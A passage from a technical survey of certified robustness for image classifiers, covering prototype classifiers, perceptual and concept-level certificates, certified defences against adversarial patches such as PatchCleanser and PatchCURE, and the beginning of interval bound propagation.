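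On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, with 400 prototypes per class, the average radius was 0.39 with the triangle inequality, 1.86 with the two-prototype formula and 1.96 after excluding impossible pixel values. The exact average was 1.99. Each image had 3,600 rival prototypes, but on average fewer than two required a quadratic program, and the whole calculation took about half a second per image.

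The better proof also changes the results for an existing model. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 for a classifier trained with GLVQ (generalized learning vector quantization), a method that moves prototypes towards images of their own class and away from others. For the same classifier, Voráček and Hein calculated an exact figure of 67.1%. They also trained their own prototypes to maximise the average certified radius, with a cap on each image's contribution so that a few very safe images could not dominate. At radius 1.58, the results are as follows:

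| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified (%) | Upper limit from attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes trained for radius | 97.3 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| GLVQ prototypes | 95.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| Every training image as a prototype | 96.9 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| GloRob (Lipschitz-bounded network) | 97.0 | 62.8 | 81.9 |
| OrthConv (orthogonal network) | 98.1 | 61.0 | 75.5 |

For the prototype classifiers, the last two columns agree because the calculation is exact. GloRob's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 62.8% and 81.9%, so the network may be more robust than the best prototype classifier. The prototypes have the better guarantee because their boundary is simple enough to compute. With strong noise (σ = 1), randomized smoothing certifies 44.9% at radius 2, compared with 56.1% for the prototypes. With σ = 0.5, it does better than the prototypes at radius 1.5 (81.8% against 75.5%) but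 certifies nothing at radius 2.

The same prototypes also give exact radii in other norms. They classify 85.8% of the test images correctly under any change within an ℓ1 radius of 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 or an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. A neural network trained for all three norms at once certifies 79.2%. The prototypes do worse than neural networks against larger ℓ∞ changes. At a radius of 0.3, even prototypes trained for the ℓ∞ norm certify only 78.7% of the images, while the best neural networks certify about 93%.

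In these classifiers, the distances to the prototypes provide both the explanation and the robustness guarantee. They determine the answer, show which stored example the image resembles most, and give the radius of the guarantee. The shortest step to the boundary between two prototypes removes a little of one and adds a little of the other, so a person may be able to read it as a counterfactual. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which adversarial examples against GLVQ classifiers looked like blends of two classes instead of noise.

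### Perceptual distance

Pixel distances work much worse for photographs. The GLVQ classifier reaches only 48.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with 128 prototypes per class. Two photographs of dogs can differ in nearly every pixel, so the nearest prototype often belongs to the wrong class.

Voráček and Hein therefore replaced the pixel distance with LPIPS, a distance intended to match human judgements of image similarity. LPIPS feeds both images into AlexNet, an early image network whose weights stay fixed. At every position in several of its layers, it rescales the list of channel values to length 1. It then averages the squared differences between the two images' lists over the positions in each layer, adds these averages across layers and takes the square root. The result is an ordinary ℓ2 distance in an embedding space, where each image is one long list of rescaled features.

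The threat model also uses this distance, so the two-prototype formula applies in the embedding exactly as it did for pixels. The certified radii can be even larger because the embedding of a real image has no negative values and every rescaled list in it has length 1. Most points near an embedded image break these rules, so they correspond to no image and the proof can exclude them.

On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier has a clean accuracy of 80.3% and a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Voráček and Hein compare it with a network that Laidlaw and colleagues adversarially trained against perceptual attacks, which has an accuracy of 71.6% on clean images and 9.8% under attack. The same kind of attack leaves the prototype classifier with 70.3%, so its robust accuracy lies between 40.5% and 70.3%. To Voráček and Hein's knowledge, these were the first certificates for a perceptual distance.

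A perceptual guarantee covers every image whose AlexNet features are close enough to those of the original. It does not cover every image that looks the same to a person, because faint noise can change AlexNet's features a great deal. An attack that changes pixels by at most 1/255 (ℓ∞), the smallest step in an ordinary image, reduces the perceptual classifier's accuracy to 49%, and a limit of 4/255 reduces it to 2%. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, its accuracy under attack is 51%, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is above 70%.

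This does not contradict the certificate, since the altered images lie outside the LPIPS radius. But it does mean that LPIPS poorly describes which changes people fail to notice when somebody is searching for exceptions. LPIPS normally includes weights fitted to human judgements, but Voráček and Hein left them out to compare their results with those of Laidlaw and colleagues. The distance they certify therefore depends only on what AlexNet learned.

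### From the embedding back to the pixels

Most modern prototype classifiers use a deep network as the embedding and measure distances in its output. The triangle inequality still gives a robustness radius in the embedding space, but an attacker changes the input pixels. If that radius is 1 and the network can magnify a change by a factor of 50, a pixel change of length 0.02 may be enough to alter the prediction. Without a known upper bound on the magnification, the embedding radius gives no guarantee against pixel changes.

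Khan and colleagues connect the two spaces with a composition theorem. Let L be a Lipschitz constant for the embedding around an image x, so that a pixel change of length t moves the embedded image by at most Lt. If the classifier's answer stays the same within a radius ε in the embedding, it also stays the same within a radius of

ε/L

at the input. The proof takes one line, because a pixel change no longer than ε/L moves the embedded image by at most L · ε/L = ε. With ε = 1, a constant of 50 gives a radius of 0.02 and a constant of 0.5 gives a radius of 2. As with the scores of a Lipschitz-bounded network, rescaling the whole embedding does not change the radius.

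In their experiments, they try to keep L small through training. For each training image they draw one noisy neighbour, and they add a penalty to the loss when the distance between the two embedded images is more than 0.032 times the distance between the originals. They then freeze the embedding and add a prototype classifier with one prototype per class. They compare it with two linear classifiers on the same embedding, an ordinary output layer and a support vector machine, and repeat everything without the penalty. The datasets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

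On MNIST, the prototype classifier with the penalty keeps about 53% accuracy against a standard multi-step attack at an ℓ∞ bound of 0.20, while every model without the penalty is close to zero. The penalty helps much less on the colour datasets. In the table, "shortest attack" is the average ℓ2 length of the smallest successful change that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. The last row gives the share of noisy neighbours that still broke the limit after training.

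| Prototype classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without penalty (%) | 97.8 | 79.2 | 76.4 |
| Clean accuracy with penalty (%) | 98.1 | 76.5 | 67.2 |
| Shortest attack without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Shortest attack with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Limit broken (%) | 25 | 95 | 55 |

On Imagenette, the increase is within one standard deviation, and the penalty lowers clean accuracy by nine points. Raising the penalty's weight tenfold enforces the limit better, reducing the share of violations to 13%, but it also lowers the accuracy of the network with its ordinary output layer from 66% to 31%.

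Khan and colleagues found that the choice of classifier mattered more than the Lipschitz penalty. Even without the penalty, the prototype classifiers generally withstood attacks better than the linear ones. They suggest this is because an ordinary output layer has no built-in margin. But a linear layer also has an exact distance to its boundary in the embedding, so the theorem applies to it as well. Khan and colleagues also used different loss functions to attack the two kinds of classifier and restarted each attack only once, so some of the difference may come from the attacks. In a preliminary experiment, they had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack was trying to increase, which made the model look much more robust than it was.

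They call their results empirical because training checks the constraint only at sampled noisy neighbours. Each neighbour tests one direction, and random noise rarely picks the direction that an embedding magnifies most. On MNIST, the average magnification over the sampled neighbours is 0.028, below the limit of 0.032. But if the embedding, which turns 784 pixel values into 16 numbers, were linear, it could respond to at most 16 independent directions. An average of 0.028 over random directions would then require a magnification of at least 0.028 × √(784/16) = 0.196 in the worst direction, which is six times the limit. A radius calculated with L = 0.032 would therefore be at least six times too large. For CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives at least 0.56, more than 17 times the limit.

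The theorem itself doesn't depend on sampling. An embedding made of length-preserving layers, like those of LipNeXt, has a known Lipschitz constant of 1, so a radius certified in the embedding would also hold for the pixels. Khan and colleagues did not test such an embedding.

### Concept bottlenecks and generated images

In a concept bottleneck model, a small change to the pixels can alter the predicted concepts, the class or both. Earlier studies disagreed about whether the bottleneck makes this more or less likely. Sinha and colleagues (2023) found that concept predictions are fragile under attack, while Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models kept more of their accuracy under weak and moderate attacks. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that such studies disagree because they measure different things. They compare models under two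 kinds of change that are more meaningful than pixel noise.

To make these changes, they use an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Partway through the generator, an added component converts the features into pairs of numbers, one pair for each concept, and then back into features. The researchers can add noise to the latent code, which changes the picture gradually, or swap the two numbers in a pair, which is meant to switch one concept on or off. The classifiers receive only the finished picture.

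The comparison is between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a concept bottleneck built on the same network. One generator produces birds like those in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and has 15 concepts. The other produces images like those in RIVAL-10, which has ten easily separated classes and 18 concepts. Zhang and colleagues keep only generated images on which both classifiers agree and treat the shared answer as correct. Accuracy in these experiments therefore means that a classifier kept its original answer, whether or not that answer was right. The table shows how often the answer changed:

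| Change to the picture | CUB, ordinary (%) | CUB, bottleneck (%) | RIVAL-10, ordinary (%) | RIVAL-10, bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent noise 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

On CUB, the bottleneck is slightly less stable in every row, but only the difference at five flipped concepts remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The choice of dataset affects stability far more than the bottleneck does.

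Zhang and colleagues define the latent noise level as a limit on the length of the change to the latent code, but their figures suggest it is the standard deviation of the noise in each number of the code. A later test with a standard deviation of 0.10 changed 39% of the ordinary network's answers, close to the 42% at noise level 0.1. The noise levels in the table should therefore not be compared with certified radii.

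### Certificates for codes and concepts

Zhang and colleagues certify latent codes by applying randomized smoothing before the generator. They add Gaussian noise to the code, generate 1,000 images, count the classifier's predictions and use the standard formula to compute a radius, measured as a distance between latent codes. With σ = 0.10 on CUB, the smoothed ordinary network keeps its original prediction for 81.7% of the images, with an average radius of 0.103 among them. The bottleneck keeps its prediction for 77.2%, with an average radius of 0.092. On RIVAL-10, both keep every prediction, and their radii are close to 2.5σ, about the most that 1,000 samples can certify.

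The certificate for concepts measures an attack by the number of concepts it flips, which is the ℓ0 norm of the change. Each noisy copy flips every concept independently with probability ρ, and the smoothed classifier again returns the most frequent answer. The proof uses the same worst-case reasoning as Gaussian smoothing. If ρ = 0.1 and an attacker flips one concept, the share of copies with that concept's original value falls from 90% to 10%, and the share with the opposite value rises from 10% to 90%. In the worst case, all the votes against the winner come from copies with the opposite value, which the attack makes nine times as common.

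With ρ = 0.1, certifying one flip requires the winner to have more than 94.4% of the votes if all the others go to a single rival. At 94.4%, the winner may have every vote from the 90% of copies that keep the concept's value, but only 4.4 points from the 10% with the opposite value, a 44% share of those copies. After the attack, 90% of copies have the opposite value, so the winner's total falls to 10% + 0.9 × 44%, or almost exactly half. With ρ = 0.2, the threshold is only 87.5%, but each copy has more flipped concepts, so the classifier's votes are less consistent.

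On CUB at ρ = 0.1, the average certified radius is 0.002 flips for the ordinary network and 0.001 for the bottleneck, so at most about one image in 500 is certified against a single flip. On RIVAL-10, the averages are 1.83 and 1.82 flips.

A low figure on CUB is not necessarily a fault. Two bird species may differ in only a few features, so a picture with a different wing colour may show a different species. A model that bases its answer on concepts should respond when a relevant concept changes. It's reasonable to want the same answer after small pixel changes, but a large concept radius could also mean that the classifier ignores its concepts.

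The concept certificate also covers fewer cases than its main theorem states. The theorem, as written, applies to any concept representation in which at most a given number of concepts have changed, but the proof covers only exact swaps. An attacker can adjust the numbers in the representation slightly without flipping any concept. Zhang and colleagues ran a gradient-based attack of this kind on CUB. At an attack size of 0.03, it reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 58.5% for the smoothed ordinary network and from 82.5% to 55.5% for the smoothed bottleneck.

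The bottleneck did better than the ordinary network under the same attack on the latent code, though not under random noise. Without smoothing, it kept 23.5% of its answers at an attack size of 0.03, compared with 8% for the ordinary network. In concept space at size 0.01, however, the bottleneck kept 60.5% and the ordinary network 72%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out some harmful variation but also gives attackers a new target. Their results do not rule out the simpler possibility that the bottleneck's gradients were less useful to the attack on the latent code.

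They also suggest that bottlenecks are most useful when classes resemble one another. After they added ten similar classes to RIVAL-10, latent noise of 0.3 changed 8.0% of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers and 6.1% of its bottleneck's. But when they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, another standard network, the bottleneck did worse, with 10.0% of its answers changed compared with 6.7% for the ordinary network. So the advantage may depend more on the underlying network than on the classes.

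Adding a prototype layer to a deep network does not by itself make the network more stable. In the same tests, PixPNet, a deep network that compares parts of an image with learned prototypes, changed its answers slightly more often than the ordinary network under both kinds of noise. At σ = 0.10, its average latent radius was 0.068, compared with 0.103 for the ordinary network.

### What an attack on the pixels can still change

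Neither smoothing certificate for generated images covers an ordinary pixel attack. The latent certificate applies to images that the generator produces from nearby codes, and the concept certificate applies to images that it produces after a few concepts are flipped. Adding faint noise to a generated image almost always gives an image that the generator cannot produce. An attacker who adds such noise could therefore change the class, however large the latent or concept radius is. Zhang and colleagues state that their evaluation does not replace tests in pixel space and that results may differ for real photographs.

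As with saliency maps, a certificate for the class does not guarantee that the explanation stays the same. The flipped concepts belong to the generator, but the user reads the classifier's concept predictions, which may change within the certified radius.

### Do the prototypes and concepts mean what they seem to?

A prototype is useful as an explanation only if a person can see from it what the classifier compares. This is easy to check for MNIST classifiers that use pixel distances, because the prototype is an image and the classifier compares only pixels. The perceptual classifier is harder to inspect because Voráček and Hein train its prototypes in the embedding, where most points correspond to no image, so a prototype may have no image to show.

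Khan and colleagues store each prototype as an image. It starts as a randomly chosen training image, and training then adjusts its pixels to improve the classification. These adjustments follow gradients through the embedding network, which is also how an attacker makes an adversarial example. If the network is sensitive to faint noise, training can move a prototype far in the embedding space without visibly changing the image. A person would then see an ordinary training image, while the classifier would compare its input with a point far from that training image's original embedding.

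A small Lipschitz constant limits this effect, because a faint change can then move the prototype only slightly. But it does not guarantee that images close together in the embedding look alike. An embedding that sends every image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of zero, yet every image is equally close to every prototype. The claim that "this looks like that" holds only if distances in the embedding reflect visible differences, and neither the composition theorem nor the training penalty ensures that.

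The results on RIVAL-10 give some reason to doubt that the concept labels are accurate. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 10 of the 18 concepts, the bottleneck model still predicted the same class for 94% of the images. A model that relies on these concepts should often change its prediction if more than half of them really changed in the picture. Perhaps the generator still drew much the same object, so the flips changed the concept values more than the picture. Or perhaps there was leakage, meaning that the model's concept scores carry information about the class that has little to do with the concepts' names.

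Neither Khan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on people. Khan and colleagues say that their MNIST model fails only when a digit has become hard to recognise, but this is their own impression. Zhang and colleagues used classifiers trained on the generator's concept numbers to decide whether a concept had flipped. Showing people the pictures before and after each flip would establish whether the named attribute had visibly changed.

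## Certified defences against adversarial patches

A patch attack, such as a printed sticker on an object, can change pixels by any amount, but only within one small region. A certificate must prove that no single region of that size can outweigh the evidence from the rest of the image.

On ImageNet, researchers usually test defences against a square patch of 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of a 224 × 224 image. The patch can lie in any of 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, including on top of the object. The attacker knows the defence and chooses the patch's position and content separately for each image. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) point out in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that an attacker can also share a successful patch, which then threatens a fleet of cars with the same vision system.

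Ordinary networks have almost no resistance to patches. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, and it misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 ImageNet images. They identified two causes. First, each feature in the network's last layer depends on an area of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the image, so a patch anywhere can affect most of the features. Second, the network averages the features, so a few extremely large values can outweigh all the others.

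### Regions that score separately

The area of the image that a feature depends on is called its receptive field. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, had already built a network with small receptive fields to make its decisions easier to explain. Their network, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3 × 3 convolutions replaced by 1 × 1 convolutions, which do not mix neighbouring positions. Each feature in the last layer therefore has a square receptive field 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

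A linear classifier converts each of these features into a score for every class. A class's score for the whole image is exactly the average of its local scores over all the squares. These local scores can be displayed as an evidence map. With 33-pixel squares, BagNet ranks the correct class in its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel squares, it does so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet.

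This structure also helps against patches, because a patch can affect only the squares that overlap it.

### Counting the votes

The simplest patch certificate is based on voting. Suppose that a network scores 10 × 10 = 100 regions, each region votes for one class, and a patch touches at most 3 × 3 = 9 regions, wherever it lies. The attacker can switch those nine votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch reduces the lead by two. The lead can shrink by at most 18, so a lead of 19 or more guarantees that the prediction won't change. If the winner has 55 votes and the runner-up 35, the worst possible attack leaves them at 46 and 44.

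In a real network, the number of regions that a patch touches along one side is at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉,

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field, s the distance between neighbouring regions, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. BagCert, the defence of Metzen and Yatsura, has 56 × 56 = 3,136 regions on ImageNet, each 17 pixels wide and 4 pixels from the next. A 32-pixel patch touches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/4 = 12 regions along each side, or 144 in total, so a lead of more than 288 votes is enough. With 33-pixel receptive fields at the same spacing, the patch could touch 256 regions and the lead would have to exceed 512.

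This rule is cautious because it assumes that every region under the patch voted for the winner. BagCert checks each patch position separately. It removes the regions that the patch touches and certifies the position if the winner's lead among the remaining regions is larger than the number removed. In the example with 100 regions, a vote of 54 to 37 fails the simple rule because the lead is only 17. But if the winner leads by at most three votes within any block of nine, its lead outside the block is at least 14, which is more than nine, so the answer is safe. On ImageNet, checking each position separately raised BagCert's certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9%.

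BagCert obtains all its votes from one run of the network and certifies 50,000 ImageNet images in about seven minutes. Metzen and Yatsura also train the network to widen the correct class's lead in votes. A yes-or-no vote has no useful gradient, so during training they use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) classifies an image by counting votes from small parts of it. For each part, it blanks out the rest of the image and classifies what remains. Because the number of parts is finite, the count is exact and the certificate is deterministic, unlike in randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the method has a clean accuracy of 83.8% and certifies 57.6% of the images against 5-by-5 patches. The first patch certificate, based on interval bounds, had a clean accuracy of 47.8% and certified 30.3% of the images.

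The parts can be square blocks or vertical strips. Strips are much faster because there are fewer of them, but how well they work depends heavily on the shape of the patch. With strips 4 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch touches 8 of the roughly 30 strips in a CIFAR-10 image, while a patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high touches 27. Both patches cover about the same area, but Metzen and Yatsura found that the wide one reduced the strip method's certified accuracy almost to zero.

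### Why unlimited scores need a mask

BagNet adds up scores instead of votes, and a score has no upper limit. Suppose ten regions lie in a row and a patch can touch two neighbouring regions. The correct class scores 3 in each region, which totals 30, and a rival class scores 1 in each, which totals 10. If an attacker raises the rival's score to 1,000 in two regions, the rival wins easily, even though the correct class still scores higher in the other eight.

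One remedy is to clip the scores so that no region can contribute more than a fixed amount. PatchGuard instead uses robust masking. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, finds the window of neighbouring regions with the highest total, and removes that window from the sum. The window is as large as the largest block of regions that a patch can touch. PatchGuard then predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

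Robust masking limits the evidence an attacker can add. Let t be a rival's evidence outside the patch and e the evidence the attacker creates inside it. The affected regions fit in one window, so the window with the highest total contains at least e. Removing that window leaves the rival with at most t + e − e = t, however large e is. In the example, this leaves the rival with 8.

The attacker can also erase the correct class's evidence under the patch, which reduces that class's total from 30 to 24. PatchGuard then removes the class's strongest remaining window, which leaves 18. This is more than the rival's 8, so the correct class still wins. PatchGuard certifies an image if the correct class wins this comparison against every rival at every patch position.

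*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that PatchGuard guarantees nothing against a patch even slightly larger than the assumed size. In the example, a patch touching three regions would leave one score of 1,000 outside the removed window.

### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the masks from the features to the image. It covers part of the image, classifies what remains, and compares the predictions for different masks. It therefore works with any classifier, including those with large receptive fields.

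PatchCleanser needs a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it lies. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224 × 224 image, the standard set has 6 × 6 = 36 masks. Each is 64 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks are at most 33 pixels apart. To classify an image, PatchCleanser does the following:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the result. If all 36 answers agree, return that answer.
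2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the most common one, keep it in place, and add every mask in turn as a second mask.
3. If the answer stays the same under every second mask, return it.
4. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

The certificate requires the unaltered image and its correct label. The image is certified if the classifier gives the correct label under each mask alone and under every pair of masks. There are 36 masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs, so the check takes 666 evaluations.

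To see why this is enough, suppose that an image passes the check and an attacker then adds a patch. Some mask, M, covers the whole patch. With M in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier gives the correct label. There are then three possibilities:

- If all the first-round answers agree, they agree on the correct label, because M's answer is correct.
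- If the correct label is not the most common answer, M goes to the second round. With M in place, no second mask can expose the patch, so every answer is correct and M passes the test. A mask with a wrong answer cannot pass, because adding M as its second mask hides the patch and changes the answer to the correct one.
- If the correct label is the most common answer, every mask in the second round started with a wrong answer. All of them fail for the same reason, and PatchCleanser returns the most common answer.

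PatchCleanser therefore returns the correct label in every case. The proof holds regardless of how the classifier responds when any part of the patch is visible.

A clean image usually needs only the 36 first-round evaluations, and each mask that goes to the second round adds 35 more. Xiang and colleagues measured 672 milliseconds per ImageNet image. Using fewer masks reduces the computation, but each mask must be larger and hides more of the image. Their fastest setting took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

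The masks also have to match the possible shapes of the patch. Xiang and colleagues showed that six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the image. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles and 68.2% against squares alone.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The following table compares the defences at three patch sizes. Clean accuracy varies slightly with the assumed patch size, and the figures here are for the 2% setting.

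| Defence | Clean (%) | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Derandomized smoothing | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |
| BagCert | 45.3 | 27.8 | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6 | 32.3 | 26.0 | 19.7 |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet | 81.6 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| PatchCleanser with vision transformer | 83.9 | 66.4 | 62.1 | 59.0 |

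PatchCleanser more than doubled the best earlier certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, and its clean accuracy is within one percentage point of the undefended networks'. With a vision transformer, its certified accuracy is higher than the clean accuracy of any of the earlier defences. Part of the improvement comes from better classifiers trained on more data, but the extra data made little difference. PatchCleanser still reached 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy when the transformer was trained only on the standard ImageNet training set.

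### Robustness, accuracy and speed

PatchGuard and BagCert are nearly as fast as an undefended network, while PatchCleanser is many times slower. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches to allow intermediate speeds. The first layers of a PatchCURE network have small receptive fields, so a patch corrupts only some of their features. These layers run only once. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to the features, and only the remaining layers run again for each mask.

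The main version uses a vision transformer, which divides the image into 14 × 14 tiles. Attention normally carries information between all the tiles, but in PatchCURE's first layers it works only within small groups. A group can be a strip 32 pixels wide or a square of 32 by 32 pixels. All the defended networks in this table face a 2% patch and run on the same graphics card:

| Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Images per second |
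|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended vision transformer | 83.7 | 0 | 192 |
| PatchCURE, strips, masks after all 12 layers | 78.3 | 44.2 | 190 |
| PatchCURE, squares, masks after all 12 layers | 71.3 | 46.8 | 158 |
| PatchCURE, strips, masks after 6 layers | 81.8 | 47.5 | 34 |
| PatchCleanser, fast setting | 82.0 | 55.1 | 12.5 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 82.5 | 61.1 | 2.1 |
| ECViT | 78.6 | 41.7 | 2.3 |
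| PatchGuard | 54.6 | 26.0 | 177 |

ECViT uses derandomized smoothing with a vision transformer. The fastest PatchCURE network has almost the same clean accuracy as ECViT, certifies slightly more images and is more than 80 times as fast. Its certified accuracy is 18 points higher than PatchGuard's at about the same speed.

Masking earlier improves certified accuracy less than the table might suggest. With strips, moving the masks from after the last layer to before the first raises it only from 44.2% to 47.8% and cuts the speed to about a tenth. When the masks come before the first layer, switching from strips to squares raises accuracy to 61.6%, presumably because square masks hide less of the picture. Xiang and colleagues write that PatchCURE is the most robust defence at every speed, but this is true only if PatchCleanser counts as one of its settings. In their own comparison, PatchCleanser's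 fast setting beats the nearest PatchCURE networks.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends patch certificates to multi-label images, still treats PatchCleanser as the best defence for single-label images. *CertMask* reports certified accuracies up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's, using a single round of masking. Its masks overlap so that a fixed number of them, k, cover each possible patch position. If the predictions for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly k votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the most common prediction.

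The theorems in CertMask's main text prove that the masks cover the patch, but this does not make the voting rule safe. Suppose there are 36 masks and k = 4. The four masks that cover the patch give the correct answer, "dog". If the attack changes 31 of the other 32 answers to "cat" and leaves one as "dog", "dog" has five votes. No class has exactly four, so the rule returns "cat". This could happen even if the classifier is correct on every masked version of the clean image. PatchCleanser's second round excludes such cases. Xiang and colleagues also describe a version of PatchCleanser with the same guarantee whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it has lower clean accuracy. Without a further argument for its voting rule, CertMask's reported gain is not firm evidence of better certificates.

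*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection accuracies of 70.1% with a vision transformer and 73.6% with a residual network for 2% patches on ImageNet. Detection is easier to certify because the system may raise an alarm instead of recovering the correct label. Minority Reports, an older method that raises an alarm whenever its masked predictions disagree, had already reached 74.3% with a vision transformer. But an attacker can force such a system to raise an alarm every time, which is a serious problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

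*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) uses a vision transformer to certify that the correct label stays among the top few predictions, a weaker guarantee than keeping it first. *MRCert* (2026) addresses images that already contain a patch when the system receives them, whereas PatchCleanser's check needs the clean image.

### What an evidence map explains

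In a voting classifier such as BagCert, the local votes that explain a decision also provide its guarantee. A person can check the guarantee for any patch position by crossing out the regions of the evidence map that the patch touches and counting the remaining votes. PatchGuard removes the strongest window of evidence for each class, even when the image is clean. That evidence does not count towards the decision, so a faithful map has to show the window as empty.

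Evidence maps are faithful, but the evidence they show can be surprising. Brendel and Bethge found that most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on features such as animals' eyes and legs. However, BagNet often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up in photographs. It recognised book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts. In one picture, the edges of sliced cucumber led it to predict "Granny Smith", a green apple. BagNet also does not take into account how the parts of an object fit together, so five separate wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

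The maps make such shortcuts easy to find but do not fully explain them. A map can show that a 33-pixel square strongly supports "tench", but not why, because a deep network computes the square's score. Someone has to look at many high-scoring squares to work out that they contain fingers.

Ordinary networks may rely on similar evidence, even though this is harder to see. Brendel and Bethge scrambled images in a way that kept their textures but destroyed many of their shapes. People found the scrambled images much harder to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16, an ordinary network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Brendel and Bethge also used BagNet's maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from four ordinary networks. Hiding these parts affected the networks' answers more than hiding parts chosen by several attribution methods that had full access to the networks. The deeper networks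 were less sensitive to this masking, which suggests that they rely more on relationships between distant parts of an image.

PatchCleanser does not provide an additive map, because its classifier can combine information from the whole image. Its certificate still proves that the classifier reaches the same decision when any two masks cover the image, but it does not show which of the remaining pixels produced that decision. During an attack, a mask that passes the second round may also indicate where the patch is.

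PatchCURE can keep the additive structure if the masks come after all the layers with small receptive fields. Only an average and a linear classifier then remain, so each masked prediction is a sum of local scores, as in BagNet. With a vision transformer and square groups, this placement lowers clean accuracy by 11 points and certified accuracy by 14 points compared with PatchCleanser's most robust setting. A PatchCURE network with BagNet's 17-pixel receptive fields reaches 65.4% clean and 44.1% certified accuracy, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard with receptive fields of the same size. Widening the receptive fields to 45 pixels raises clean accuracy to 72.4%, but the map becomes coarser and certified accuracy falls to 34.9%.

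## Interval bound propagation and certified training

An ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel slightly, whereas a patch attacker can change only one region. Gaussian smoothing and LipNeXt certify an ℓ2 radius, which gives only weak guarantees against ℓ∞ changes. Bound propagation starts from the range of values that each pixel may take. Layer by layer, it computes ranges that contain every value the network can produce for any permitted image. If these ranges guarantee a positive margin over every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

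### Carrying a range through two layers

The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), describes each range by its centre μ and its half-width r. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the new centres and half-widths are

Wμ + b and |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the half-width, because a negative weight reverses a range without narrowing it. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

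Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a single rival class:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, margin = ReLU(h₁) + ReLU(h₂) − 1.

For the input (1, 0.5), the margin is 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1. If each input may change by up to ε = 0.3, IBP gives these ranges:

| Value | Centre ± half-width | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 ± 0.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 | – |
| x₂ | 0.5 ± 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | – |
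| h₁ | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Margin | 1.05 ± 1.15 | −0.1 to 2.2 | – |

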